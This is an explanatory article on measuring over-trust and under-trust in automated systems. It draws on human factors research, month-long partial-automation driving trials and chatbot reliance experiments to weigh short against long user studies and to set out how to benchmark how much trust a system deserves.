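# Detecting over-trust and under-trust in automated systems through long-term user studies

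## What over-trust and under-trust are

People over-trust an automated system when they believe it is more capable than it is, and under-trust it when they believe it is less capable. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have investigated both errors since at least the 1980s. They began with cockpits and industrial plants, and the same questions now arise with driving aids, medical decision tools and AI assistants. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions much of the later research has adopted, describes automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes.

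Over-trust and under-trust can both do harm. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. They also describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for at least a day and ran aground. As an example of under-trust, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefit of automation.

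Researchers can catch such errors with a long-term user study, in which they measure the same people repeatedly over days, weeks or months of use. People's opinions of a system form and change with experience, so the timing of measurements matters. Choosing what to measure is equally important, because everyday language doesn't separate trust, trustworthiness and reliance, and each can change without the others.

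### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See define trust as a user's attitude that a system will help achieve the user's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the user could lose by it. For example, a driver following a navigation app through an unfamiliar town to a job interview cannot tell whether the route is good, and if it is bad, she misses the interview. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) points out that nobody needs trust when the outcome is certain or does not matter.

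Trustworthiness is how well a system does what the user needs in a given kind of situation. A navigation app, for example, finds good routes through a particular town at some rate, regardless of how much people trust it. Researchers have to measure trustworthiness by testing the system, separately from what users report.

Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act or following its advice. When the driver turns left on the app's instruction, she relies on the app, whatever she thinks of it.

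Lee and See connect the attitude to the behaviour through a sequence borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The driver believes that the app accounts for one-way streets, feels she can count on it, decides to follow it, and turns. Trust is the feeling that she can count on the app. Workload, awareness of the situation and confidence in one's own skill also affect behaviour. Lee and See therefore do not define trust as an intention or an act, because a researcher who did so could mistake the effect of a heavier workload for a change in trust.

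Other researchers use "trust" to mean an intention. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which Lee and See describe as the most widely accepted definition in the general study of trust. The two definitions are sometimes confused, as when Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, credit Lee and See with the "willingness" version. Anyone who compares trust scores across studies should check which of the two the researchers asked about, since a person can think well of a system and still be unwilling to risk much by relying on it.

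### Mismatch in either direction

Over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's trustworthiness, and under-trust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See draw this as a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the user's trust on the vertical axis. Trust equals capability along the diagonal. The region above the diagonal is over-trust, and the region below it is what they call distrust. "Under-trust" is the clearer name, because "distrust" in ordinary speech can also describe a justified response to a bad system.

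A researcher therefore cannot identify over-trust or under-trust from the level of trust alone. The figures below are invented and use the user's belief about accuracy as a proxy for trust. This simplifies Lee and See's sequence, in which beliefs underlie trust but are distinct from it.

| Routes the app gets right, per 100 | Routes the user believes it gets right, per 100 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
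| 98 | 98 | Match |
| 70 | 98 | Over-trust |
| 98 | 70 | Under-trust |
| 40 | 55 | Over-trust |

Whether users over-trust an app depends on how reliable it is as well as how much they trust it. A user who trusts an app almost completely is not making a mistake if it gets 98 of 100 routes right. A user who expects just over half of an app's routes to be right over-trusts it if only 40 in 100 are. For the same reason, a rise in trust scores from one month to the next can mean either that users are drifting into over-trust or that they are catching up with a good system they had underrated.

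### Misuse, disuse, automation bias and complacency

An older set of terms describes what people do with automation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as over-reliance, in which people rely on automation when they should not and then fail to monitor it or make biased decisions. They defined disuse as the neglect or underuse of automation. They used abuse to describe designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the people who have to work with the result. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

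Lee and See connect trust to use cautiously, saying that over-trust may lead to misuse and under-trust may lead to disuse. Disuse can also occur without under-trust. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers ignore the base rate, or how rarely the dangerous condition occurs. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm sounds in 99% of the checks with a fault and 1% of the checks without one. A thousand checks then produce about 11 alarms, of which 1 is genuine. An operator who expects any given alarm to be false will be right about ten times in eleven, so he does not under-trust it. If he disconnects the alarm, that is still disuse. He loses the one genuine warning, and he can no longer treat silence as almost perfect evidence that nothing is wrong.

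Automation bias and complacency are both forms of misuse. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over information that contradicts it. Complacency is insufficient monitoring of a system, usually one the user believes is reliable. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish the two by the type of error that exposes them when a system first fails after a run of correct operation. Automation bias appears when the system gives wrong advice, and complacency appears when it fails to give advice. For example, a driver shows automation bias if she follows a navigation app's directions past a "road closed" sign into a closed street. If the app doesn't warn her of the closure, she shows complacency by missing the sign because she no longer looks for signs.

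An operator can be complacent without over-trusting the system. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when an operator has several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. An overloaded operator may stop checking a system even when they know its weaknesses well.

Researchers also cannot identify in advance who will misuse automation by asking people how trusting they are. In an experiment reported by Lee and See, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) gave people a questionnaire on their general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers caught 53.4% of its failures and low scorers caught 18.7%, the reverse of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can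 do, but say this needs more study.

Research on AI advice tools has moved towards scoring single decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments of this kind in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Counting these cases is useful, but it doesn't measure over-trust and under-trust. A user might know that a tool is right 98 times in 100, be unable to tell which 2 answers are wrong, and do much worse alone. If she accepts all 100 answers, she is counted as over-relying twice, even though her trust matches the tool's accuracy exactly.

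Raees and Papangelis would still call her reliance inappropriate, because they think a person who merely complies with an accurate system has not shown any ability to tell good advice from bad. It is reasonable to want that ability in a doctor or a pilot, but that standard tests the user's skill, and her opinion of the tool may need no correction.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

A user's trust can also be right overall but wrong in nearly every specific case. Lee and See therefore distinguish three aspects of a good match between trust and a system's capabilities.

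Calibration is the match between a user's trust and the system's trustworthiness. On a graph of one against the other, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Resolution is how precisely a user's trust reflects differences in the system's capability. When resolution is poor, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment.

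Suppose a navigation app picks a good route in 95 of 100 trips on motorways, 80 of 100 in towns and 50 of 100 on farm tracks, and a driver makes equal numbers of each. She expects 76, 75 and 74. She therefore under-trusts the app on motorways by 19 points and over-trusts it on farm tracks by 24. But she would appear perfectly calibrated in a study that asked one question about the app as a whole, because her average and the app's are both 75. Her trust has some specificity, since she has a separate opinion of each kind of road and ranks them correctly. It lacks resolution, because her estimates differ by only 2 points while the app's performance differs by 45.

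Another user could have the reverse problem, with a single opinion of everything the app does, including routes, arrival times and speed limits. His opinion drops sharply when the whole app gets worse and recovers when it improves. His trust has good resolution but low functional specificity, Lee and See's term for how well trust distinguishes a system's functions and modes. When only the speed limits go wrong, he will trust them too much.

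With high temporal specificity, a person's trust follows short-term changes in what the system can do, including changes caused by outside conditions. For example, a navigation app that has no data on blocked roads is less reliable after a night of heavy snow, and a driver with high temporal specificity trusts it less that morning. With low temporal specificity, her trust reflects only the long-run trend. People seem to differ a good deal in this responsiveness. Lee and See cite several studies in which some participants' trust changed substantially with the automation's capability while other participants' trust hardly changed.

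There is some evidence that users trust current AI tools more in some situations than in others. In October 2026 Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, published its yearly survey of developers. Libnanews reports in *Developers* that almost half of the respondents trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, and 6.6% were willing to trust it for important decisions. The respondents were volunteers and may not resemble developers in general. Their answers also don't show whether either attitude matches what the tools can do. A programmer who can easily check the work risks little by using AI, so the first answer may reflect convenience more than trust in Lee and See's sense.

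### Relying without trusting, and trusting without relying

Suppose the driver has come to distrust the app's shortcuts, but on the morning of the interview she is late and has no time to study a map, so she takes the shortcut. The app's log shows reliance, even though her opinion of shortcuts is as low as before. Her neighbour thinks the app is excellent but hasn't opened it for a month because he walks to work. His log looks the same as that of someone who stopped using the app because they distrusted it.

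People can trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it much. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that switching it on isn't worth the effort. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on people who put health questions to chatbots, cites experimental evidence that complexity and uncertainty affect how much people rely on AI systems without affecting how much they trust them. It is therefore risky to define over-reliance as the behavioural consequence of excessive trust, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) does. A researcher who takes that definition literally will infer excessive trust whenever people rely too much on a system, even if they were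 only in a hurry. The same paper acknowledges that the relationship between trust and reliance is not linear.

In January 2026, Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, published a survey of more than 1,100 software developers that seems at first to show the split. 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's shared record). The Japanese technology site @IT reports these figures in *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026).

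Sonar has an interest in the conclusion that people check too little, and the figures do not quite establish it. Developers who do "not fully" trust the code may expect one error in a hundred or fifty. A developer who expects one in a hundred and skips the check on a throwaway script is acting in line with her beliefs. Judging whether she made a mistake would require knowing how often the code was wrong and how much harm an error would have done.

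### What a study has to compare

Many AI systems now supply explanations, which further complicate users' trust in them. An explanation is information about how a system reached a particular output. A loan-scoring tool may list the facts about an applicant that most affected the score, an image classifier may highlight the region of an X-ray that led to its diagnosis, and a chatbot may write out reasons for its answer.

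Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information about automation: performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how it operates), and purpose (why its designers built it). Users draw inferences from one kind to another. A tool's stated reasons, for example, are information about process, but a user who finds them sensible may conclude that the tool is usually right without having seen how often it is. Her trust then rises although the tool's accuracy has not changed.

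An experiment that shows only that explanations raise trust therefore doesn't show whether the change was an improvement. Wischnewski and colleagues accounted for this in their survey of research on trust calibration. They included a study only if it assessed users' trust, defined or manipulated the system's ability, and compared the two. Studies that merely compared trust with and without an explanation were excluded. They kept 96 of more than 1,000 papers.

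A study meant to detect over-trust or under-trust has to make the same comparison for one function, in one kind of situation and at one time. Trust and trustworthiness also have to be measured on a common scale. A score of 5 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire can't be compared with 90% accuracy, but a user's estimate that the app gets 75 routes in 100 right can be compared with a tested figure. Researchers should record reliance separately, along with anything besides trust that could have produced it, such as time pressure or the lack of an alternative.

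The comparison also goes out of date, because either side can change. If the driver judges the app correctly in March and an update in April makes its routes worse, she over-trusts it in May even though her opinion of it hasn't changed.

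## Deciding whether a short study is enough

A long-term study takes far more effort than a single session because researchers have to equip people, keep them enrolled for weeks and then analyze the recordings. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues spent about a year and a half coding video of 30 commuters for *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (2023). An hour in a laboratory is enough for some questions but misleading for others, because the system may never fail in that hour, participants may be unusually alert while the system is new to them, and the researchers may have picked cases unlike those of everyday use.

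### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose a system fails in 1% of uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that n uses all go well is 0.99^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^n. This is about 18% for 20 uses, which is roughly what fits into a session, and about 95% for 300 uses. Someone who uses the system ten times a day needs a month to reach 300 uses.

| Share of uses that fail | Chance of at least one failure in 20 uses | Uses needed for a 95% chance |
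| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

As a shortcut, dividing 3 by the failure rate gives the number of uses in the last column almost exactly.

These odds also limit what participants can learn. After 20 uses of the 99% system, about 82% of them have seen no failures. The other 18% have seen at least one, so their experienced accuracy, the share of cases the system got right among those one user saw, is 95% or lower. Nobody has an experienced accuracy of 99%. If all the participants believed what they had seen, most would over-trust the system by one percentage point and the rest would under-trust it by four or more. A researcher might mistake this difference in luck for a difference in temperament.

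People usually take longer to notice a failure than the formula predicts. If they notice only half of the failures, their chance of noticing at least one in 300 uses falls from 95% to 78%. Failures also tend to cluster. A navigation app that goes wrong mainly after heavy snow can make no mistakes in 300 summer trips and then make five in one January morning.

Researchers can get round rarity with planted errors, meaning system mistakes that they introduce on purpose at a chosen time. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment of this kind. The researchers put plausible false information into a chatbot's answers in each of three tasks, gave participants a search engine, and measured over-reliance by how far the false information influenced the final submissions. Everyone in such a study meets an error.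 But a chatbot that misinforms people in every task is less accurate than most of the systems they use at home, and a participant who catches one mistake may be on guard for the rest of the hour. (When in the session the errors come may matter too.)

### Cases unlike those of everyday use

A system's true accuracy is the share it gets right of all the cases it will handle in use. A study session contains only the cases the researchers chose, and they have good reasons to choose hard ones.

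A hypothetical chatbot answers 95% of routine questions correctly and 60% of difficult ones. If nine in ten everyday questions are routine, its accuracy in everyday use is 91.5%. A researcher who wants to see plenty of mistakes gives participants equal numbers of both kinds, which lowers its accuracy in the session to 77.5%. A participant who estimates its accuracy at 85% over-trusts it in the session but under-trusts it for everyday use, so the researcher will mistake under-trust for over-trust if they compare the estimate with the session's figure.

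A study's conditions matter as much as its questions. A driving study on a demanding road may miss a change that occurs only on an easy one. In Utah, for example, a change occurred on only one of two highways (discussed below).

### Month-long trials with partial automation

Much of the evidence on how attention changes over weeks comes from cars with partial automation. These cars control their own speed, distance from the car ahead and lane position, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at once. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have lent people these cars for about a month and used cameras and sensors to record what they did.

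*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh et al., 2021) followed ten volunteers in a Volvo S90. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, and Pilot Assist, which adds steering. Drivers counted as disengaged when they handled electronics or took both hands off the wheel. Disengagement became more likely the longer people used Pilot Assist, but with cruise control alone it stayed at or below the level of manual driving.

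Three years later, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) re-analysed those ten drivers as group A and added ten more as group B and nine as group C. The table shows the share of highway driving time each group spent on tasks needing the eyes and a hand, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 |
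| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

If the researchers had ended the study of groups A and B after two weeks, they would have found that drivers were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. Over the next two weeks, those drivers were more distracted with it than without it. Group C hardly changed because its drivers were inattentive from the start, which a short study would have detected.

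The results for groups A and B are uncertain, though. Group B's 24.7% comes from roughly nine minutes of distraction in about 36 minutes of highway driving with Pilot Assist, a total shared among ten people. Group A's overall rise was not statistically significant. Its clear increases were in eating, grooming and similar tasks, and in driving with both hands off the wheel, which went from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist. Since group A is the 2021 sample, only group B is an independent repeat of the original finding.

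It is also hard to say why group C behaved differently. Volvo's dealers updated the cars' software between groups. After one update, the steering assistance dropped out less often; after the next, the reminders to hold the wheel became more urgent. But the researchers had also changed the recruitment criteria, asking group C for at least 100 miles of highway driving a week, and the training, which now emphasised the system's benefits rather than its limits. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024), Reagan said the team could not be sure whether the software explained the differences.

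Exposure is another possible explanation. In the first two weeks, Group C drove with Pilot Assist for 18 hours, or two hours per person, while Group A drove with it for 1.6 hours, or about ten minutes per person. Group C may have gone through the same relaxation within a few days, too fast for two-week periods to reveal. Either way, a researcher planning a study should count uses or hours as well as weeks, because Group C got about twelve times as much experience per person as Group A in the same two weeks.

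People also used the automation less as the month went on. Based on the recorded hours, the share of highway time with either feature switched on fell from about 20% to 12% in group A, from 20% to 13% in group B and from 62% to 48% in group C. Participants may have been disappointed with the system, or they may only have become less interested in playing with it. A single session can't detect either change, because participants use the system when the researcher asks them to.

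*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), another trial by IIHS and MIT, followed 14 people through a month with a Tesla Model 3. None had used partial automation before. The car's Autopilot checked for hands on the wheel by sensing turning force. When it sensed none for a while, it flashed a reminder, then added beeps, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip.

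The drivers set off 3,858 reminders in a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot. According to IIHS, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% from the first week to the fourth, while escalations to the stronger warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how quickly they needed to respond, and nudged the wheel in time. Video showed that in the seconds around each reminder, they increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. A researcher who counted only escalations would miss this and conclude that the drivers had become more attentive.

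One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, which shows how much a single person can affect the figures for severe warnings in a sample of 14. Mueller and colleagues analysed behaviour only around the reminders, so their study doesn't show how attentive drivers were the rest of the time. About half of the reminders came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

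### Novelty and practice in the Utah study

New users can be more careful than they will be later. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) at the University of Utah tested this on 30 drivers new to partial automation, the same 30 whom Cooper and colleagues filmed. They tested each driver on two highways, lent them the car for six to eight weeks of commuting, and then repeated the test.

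During the tests a device on the driver's forearm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a button in response. A slow press suggests that driving is taking up more of the person's mental capacity. These were the average reaction times:

| Road | Mode | Before | After 6 to 8 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight, busy highway | Manual | 431 ms | 419 ms |
| Straight, busy highway | Automation | 476 ms | 439 ms |
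| Winding mountain highway | Manual | 435 ms | 434 ms |
| Winding mountain highway | Automation | 483 ms | 479 ms |

In the first test, drivers reacted about 45 milliseconds more slowly with automation than without it. Strayer and colleagues take this to mean that drivers using automation may have been paying more attention to the road, the reverse of what critics of automation fear. After the weeks of practice, the gap on the straight highway had shrunk to 20 milliseconds, but on this measure drivers with automation were still at least as engaged as drivers without it. On the mountain road, little changed. A single-session study would have missed the decline, and so would a long study that tested people only on the mountain road.

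Slower responses may not mean that drivers were more attentive. A new user may be slow because the controls are unfamiliar, and practice would shrink that delay even if the driver watched the road as before. The team's recordings of brain activity showed no effect of automation or practice. A researcher also sat in the car throughout, which probably made everyone behave better. The statistics are also weaker than they look, because only 30 people felt the roughly 58,000 vibrations and the analysis did not allow for automation affecting some drivers more than others.

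Some of what looks like initial caution towards a system may be a reaction to being filmed or to driving somebody else's car. When Cooper and colleagues coded the commuting video, they found that drivers texted little in the first week and much more from then on. Texting rose in the same way whether or not the automation was on.

### Whether inattention shows over-trust

Drivers can become less attentive over time without trusting the system more than they should. A driver may pick up her phone because she is bored, or because answering a message now is convenient, while knowing that she might have to take over. Reagan and colleagues come close to equating growing inattention with growing over-trust when they describe disengagement as something that appeared only after drivers had used the system enough to develop trust.

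The Utah team's best evidence on this point comes from a control that the IIHS and MIT trials lacked. On one randomly chosen day each week, drivers had to do without automation. They did about as many unrelated things on those days as they did with the automation on, although a difference remained in listening to the radio, which is of little concern. On ordinary days, they did more unrelated things with the automation on than when they chose to drive manually. This is probably because they tended to take over in heavy traffic or bad weather, when they would have left the phone alone anyway, and used the automation when the road was easy.

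Drivers in the Volvo trials also chose when to switch on Pilot Assist. Part of the gap between automated and manual driving may therefore reflect easier traffic, even though the researchers compared only highway driving above 25 miles per hour. Easier traffic is a weaker explanation for the rise from one fortnight to the next, because drivers would have had to become pickier about when to use the system, or the roads would have had to get easier.

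The Utah drivers did change in one way related to the automation itself. Among those who got any warnings about their hands or eyes, the warnings became more frequent over the weeks. The drivers' beliefs are less clear. In surveys they reported trusting the automation, knowing its risks and using it selectively, but also feeling increasingly comfortable letting their minds wander. Someone who over-trusts the car could give those answers, but so could someone who judges it correctly and accepts a little danger for a more pleasant commute.

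None of these trials compared how often drivers expected to have to intervene with how often they had to. Without that comparison, it is uncertain even whether drivers trusted the car too much or too little. Suppose a new driver expects the steering to fail every mile and finds that it fails every hundred miles. She then monitors it less because she has corrected an underestimate of its reliability, but she may still be in danger because she has to be watching when it fails. The Tesla drivers had learned something true about the timing of the reminders, but that is little evidence of how good they thought the steering was.

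The driving trials are therefore better evidence that behaviour changes over weeks than that over-trust causes the change. That is still reason enough to worry about relying on a single session. To find the cause, researchers also have to ask drivers what they expect of the car at the same points in the study when cameras record their behaviour.

### What a single session can catch

Some over-reliance is so large that a one-hour study can detect it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. Before the final conversation, the chatbot was always right, always wrong, or right half the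 time, depending on the group.

Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. They learned quickly, following the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Participants who never saw the correct answers did not learn. The chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. Jones and colleagues treat this as no real difference.

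A short study is enough to show that, without feedback, people are poor at detecting a chatbot that is always wrong. The result depends on the questions, which the researchers chose for their difficulty. In a preliminary test, students choosing between two options got 47% of them right, about what guessing would give. People who can't judge an answer for themselves have little to go on except the chatbot's manner. No assistant on sale is always wrong, so the experiments don't show how far people over-trust the assistants they have.

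Reliance also changed over time differently than it did in the Volvo trials. People relied heavily on the chatbot in the early conversations and cut back only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In the final experiment, where everyone got feedback, they followed chatbots 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. In a first session, researchers may therefore observe chatbot users near their most trusting and drivers near their most careful. They can't correct early measurements by assuming that these are always too low or always too high.

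In experiments with less extreme advice, people both reject correct advice and follow wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice in 75% of trials, and participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. About two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. With one version of the interface, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice and overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice. The second version made people more compliant but no better at telling good advice from bad. A researcher who had measured only acceptance of correct advice would have called the change an improvement, but also measuring responses to wrong advice exposed the problem without extra weeks of data.

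A short study can also show how soon people intend to stop checking. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) surveyed 63 people about an AI tool for reviewing research literature that has compulsory points at which a person is supposed to check its work. After only a short time with the tool, 22 of the 63 reported that they would trust its summaries and reports without additional checking. These are self-reports, and some of these people would surely reconsider after finding an invented reference in one of their own reports. Still, the result suggests that designers who rely on human checks should be concerned from the first day that users will skip them.

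### How often researchers measure trust more than once

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covers 65 papers from 2012 to mid-2022, including 46 user studies. It reports that 63% of the studies measured trust more than once and a third only once.

The 63% refers to repeated measurements during the experimental task, which can mean ratings after each of four blocks of trials in one afternoon. Such ratings can show how trust responds to a mistake ten minutes earlier, but not whether someone still checks the system's work in week five. Most of the research was either purely theoretical or done in laboratories with simple tasks, and Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that little is known about how trust develops over long periods in real settings. Their review ends before the release of ChatGPT, so practice may have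 changed since.

The same review shows that short experiments have another weakness, because participants often have little to lose by trusting the system. About 78% of the user studies included some risk, but mostly through points or a performance bonus. Only one had a physically risky task, which was dismantling vehicle batteries. A person with nothing to lose may click "accept" just to finish early. Longer studies tend to have less of this problem because people use the system for their own commute or work.

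### A rule for choosing

A single session is enough if the question is how people respond when they first use a system, and if nearly every participant can encounter a failure during it without the researchers making the system much worse than it really is. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives roughly the number of uses each participant needs. A chatbot that gets one answer in ten wrong needs about 30 questions per person, which fits into an afternoon, provided the questions resemble those people will ask in practice.

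A long study is needed to find out whether people stay attentive, keep using the system, or learn to judge it correctly. A short study can still reveal a real problem if people rely heavily on bad advice in the first hour, since every user goes through that hour. But careful behaviour in the first hour is weak evidence about the hundredth, as groups A and B suggest, so a short study that finds nothing wrong is not enough to conclude that the system is safe from over-trust.

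Making a study longer is not enough on its own to capture very rare failures. If a parking aid fails once in 1,000 uses, each participant would need to use it about 3,000 times to be very likely to see a failure, which would take four years at two uses a day. The practical choice is a few weeks of ordinary use, long enough for habits to form, followed by a planted error under safe conditions.

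## Establishing how much trust the system deserves

Researchers can't detect over-trust or under-trust from a trust score alone. They also need a separate benchmark for how good the system is and when users would benefit from following it. To build one, they divide the task into types of cases, measure the accuracy of the system and of the unaided user on each type, and assess how serious the consequences of mistakes are.

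Researchers need to know only a system's true accuracy to judge whether a user trusts it too much or too little. When they judge how much she relies on it, they must also consider her own skill and the consequences of relying on it or not, because a mediocre system may still be the best help she has.

### Measuring the system and the user on the same kinds of case

Cases should be divided into kinds that the user can recognise before deciding. A driver knows when her trip includes farm tracks, but she can't see that her navigation app's map of the area is out of date. Road type is therefore a useful way to divide cases, but the map's age is useful only if the app displays it.

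To measure true accuracy, researchers need everyday cases of each kind and a way to mark the system's answers. Marking the answers can be the harder task. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, warns that the correct answers are often unavailable or less certain than researchers assume.

To measure unaided accuracy, researchers have to see the user work without advice. In a laboratory she can answer each question before the system does. In a study lasting weeks, she can go without the system on randomly chosen days, as the Utah drivers did.

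The invented figures below extend the earlier example of an app and a driver who makes equal numbers of trips on three kinds of road.

| Kind of road | App: good routes per 100 | Driver alone: good routes per 100 | More accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway | 95 | 90 | App |
| Town | 80 | 70 | App |
| Farm track | 50 | 75 | Driver |
| All trips | 75 | 78 | Driver |

Going by the averages alone, she should ignore the app, and she would get 78 of 100 routes right. She would get 83 right if she followed the app on motorways and in towns but found her own way on farm tracks.

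Finer divisions require more tests, because each kind needs its own sample. If researchers test the app and the driver on 100 separate town routes each, the 10-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 12 points. With 400 routes each, the margin falls to about 6.

### When to rely on the system

Let *a* be the system's accuracy on one kind of case, *h* the user's unaided accuracy, and *C* the loss from a mistake, assumed to be the same whether she or the system makes it. Her expected loss per case is (1 − *a*) × *C* if she follows the system and (1 − *h*) × *C* if she works alone, so she should rely on the system wherever *a* is greater than *h*. *C* cancels out of this comparison, so high stakes alone are no reason to prefer her own judgement.

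This rule conflicts with any fixed standard for a good enough system. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, for example, repeats an often-cited estimate that automation may do more harm than good when its reliability falls below about 70–75%. Under the rule, the threshold depends on how often the user would be right without the system. An app that is right 65% of the time helps a tourist who would be right half the time, while one that is right 90% of the time hinders a taxi driver who would be right 97% of the time.

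The rule also shows which errors of trust matter. In the earlier example, the driver believed that the app got 76 routes in 100 right on motorways, 75 in towns and 74 on farm tracks. If she knows her own accuracy, her 24-point over-trust on farm tracks does no harm, because she still thinks she is slightly better than the app and chooses her own route. Her 19-point under-trust on motorways makes her miss five good routes in every 100.

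Mistakes often differ in severity. Suppose a bad route from the app delays her by 30 minutes, while her own mistakes delay her by 10. In towns, following the app then adds an average of 0.20 × 30 = 6 minutes per trip, and going alone adds 0.30 × 10 = 3. She should go alone although the app is more accurate. But if planning her own route takes five minutes, going alone adds 8 minutes in all, and she should follow the app. In medicine, severity usually depends on the type of mistake, since a missed tumour is worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Researchers then need separate rates of misses and false alarms for the system and for the doctor.

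The user can also follow the system but check its advice. Suppose the driver catches 80% of bad routes and replaces them with good ones, but also mistakenly replaces 5% of good routes with bad ones. In 1,000 motorway trips, the app suggests 50 bad routes and 950 good ones. She corrects 40 of the bad routes but replaces about 48 of the good ones with bad ones, so checking would do harm even if it took no time. In 1,000 trips on farm tracks, the app suggests 500 bad routes, and she corrects 400 of them while replacing only 25 good ones with bad ones. If a bad route adds 30 minutes to a trip, checking on farm tracks saves an average of about 11 minutes per trip, so it is worthwhile if each check takes less time than that.

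Someone who rarely checks an accurate system may therefore be behaving sensibly. There is some evidence that people make this trade-off. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) cites an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which users weighed the effort of working through an explanation against the benefit they expected from it.

### Reliance as a decision problem

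*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general account. It begins with a contradiction in how single decisions are usually scored. In several studies, people using an AI did worse than the AI would have done alone, which suggests they followed it too little. Yet most of their losses came from accepting its mistakes, which suggests they followed it too much.

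Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. Cases where the two agree don't count, since nobody can tell whose answer she followed. They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each is to be right, and picks the likelier one. A person over-relies if her reliance level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's and under-relies if it is lower.

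Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 50 of the 60 billing questions and 10 of the 40 contract questions. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on billing and the person on contracts.

| Decision-maker | Times the AI's answer is chosen | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 60 | 80 |
| Follows the AI on 60 questions picked at random | 60 | 52 |
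| Always follows the AI | 100 | 60 |
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 40 |

The person who picks at random has exactly the ideal reliance level but still does worse than the person who always follows the AI. Guo and colleagues therefore split each person's shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss is the shortfall that would remain if the person followed the AI just as often but on the best possible cases. Discrimination loss is the rest, which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases. The random picker's shortfall of 28 answers is all discrimination loss, and the constant follower's shortfall of 20 is all reliance loss. Guo and colleagues express both losses as fractions of the most that combining the person and the AI could add. Here that is 20 answers, the gap between the ideal decision-maker and whichever of the person or the AI does better alone.

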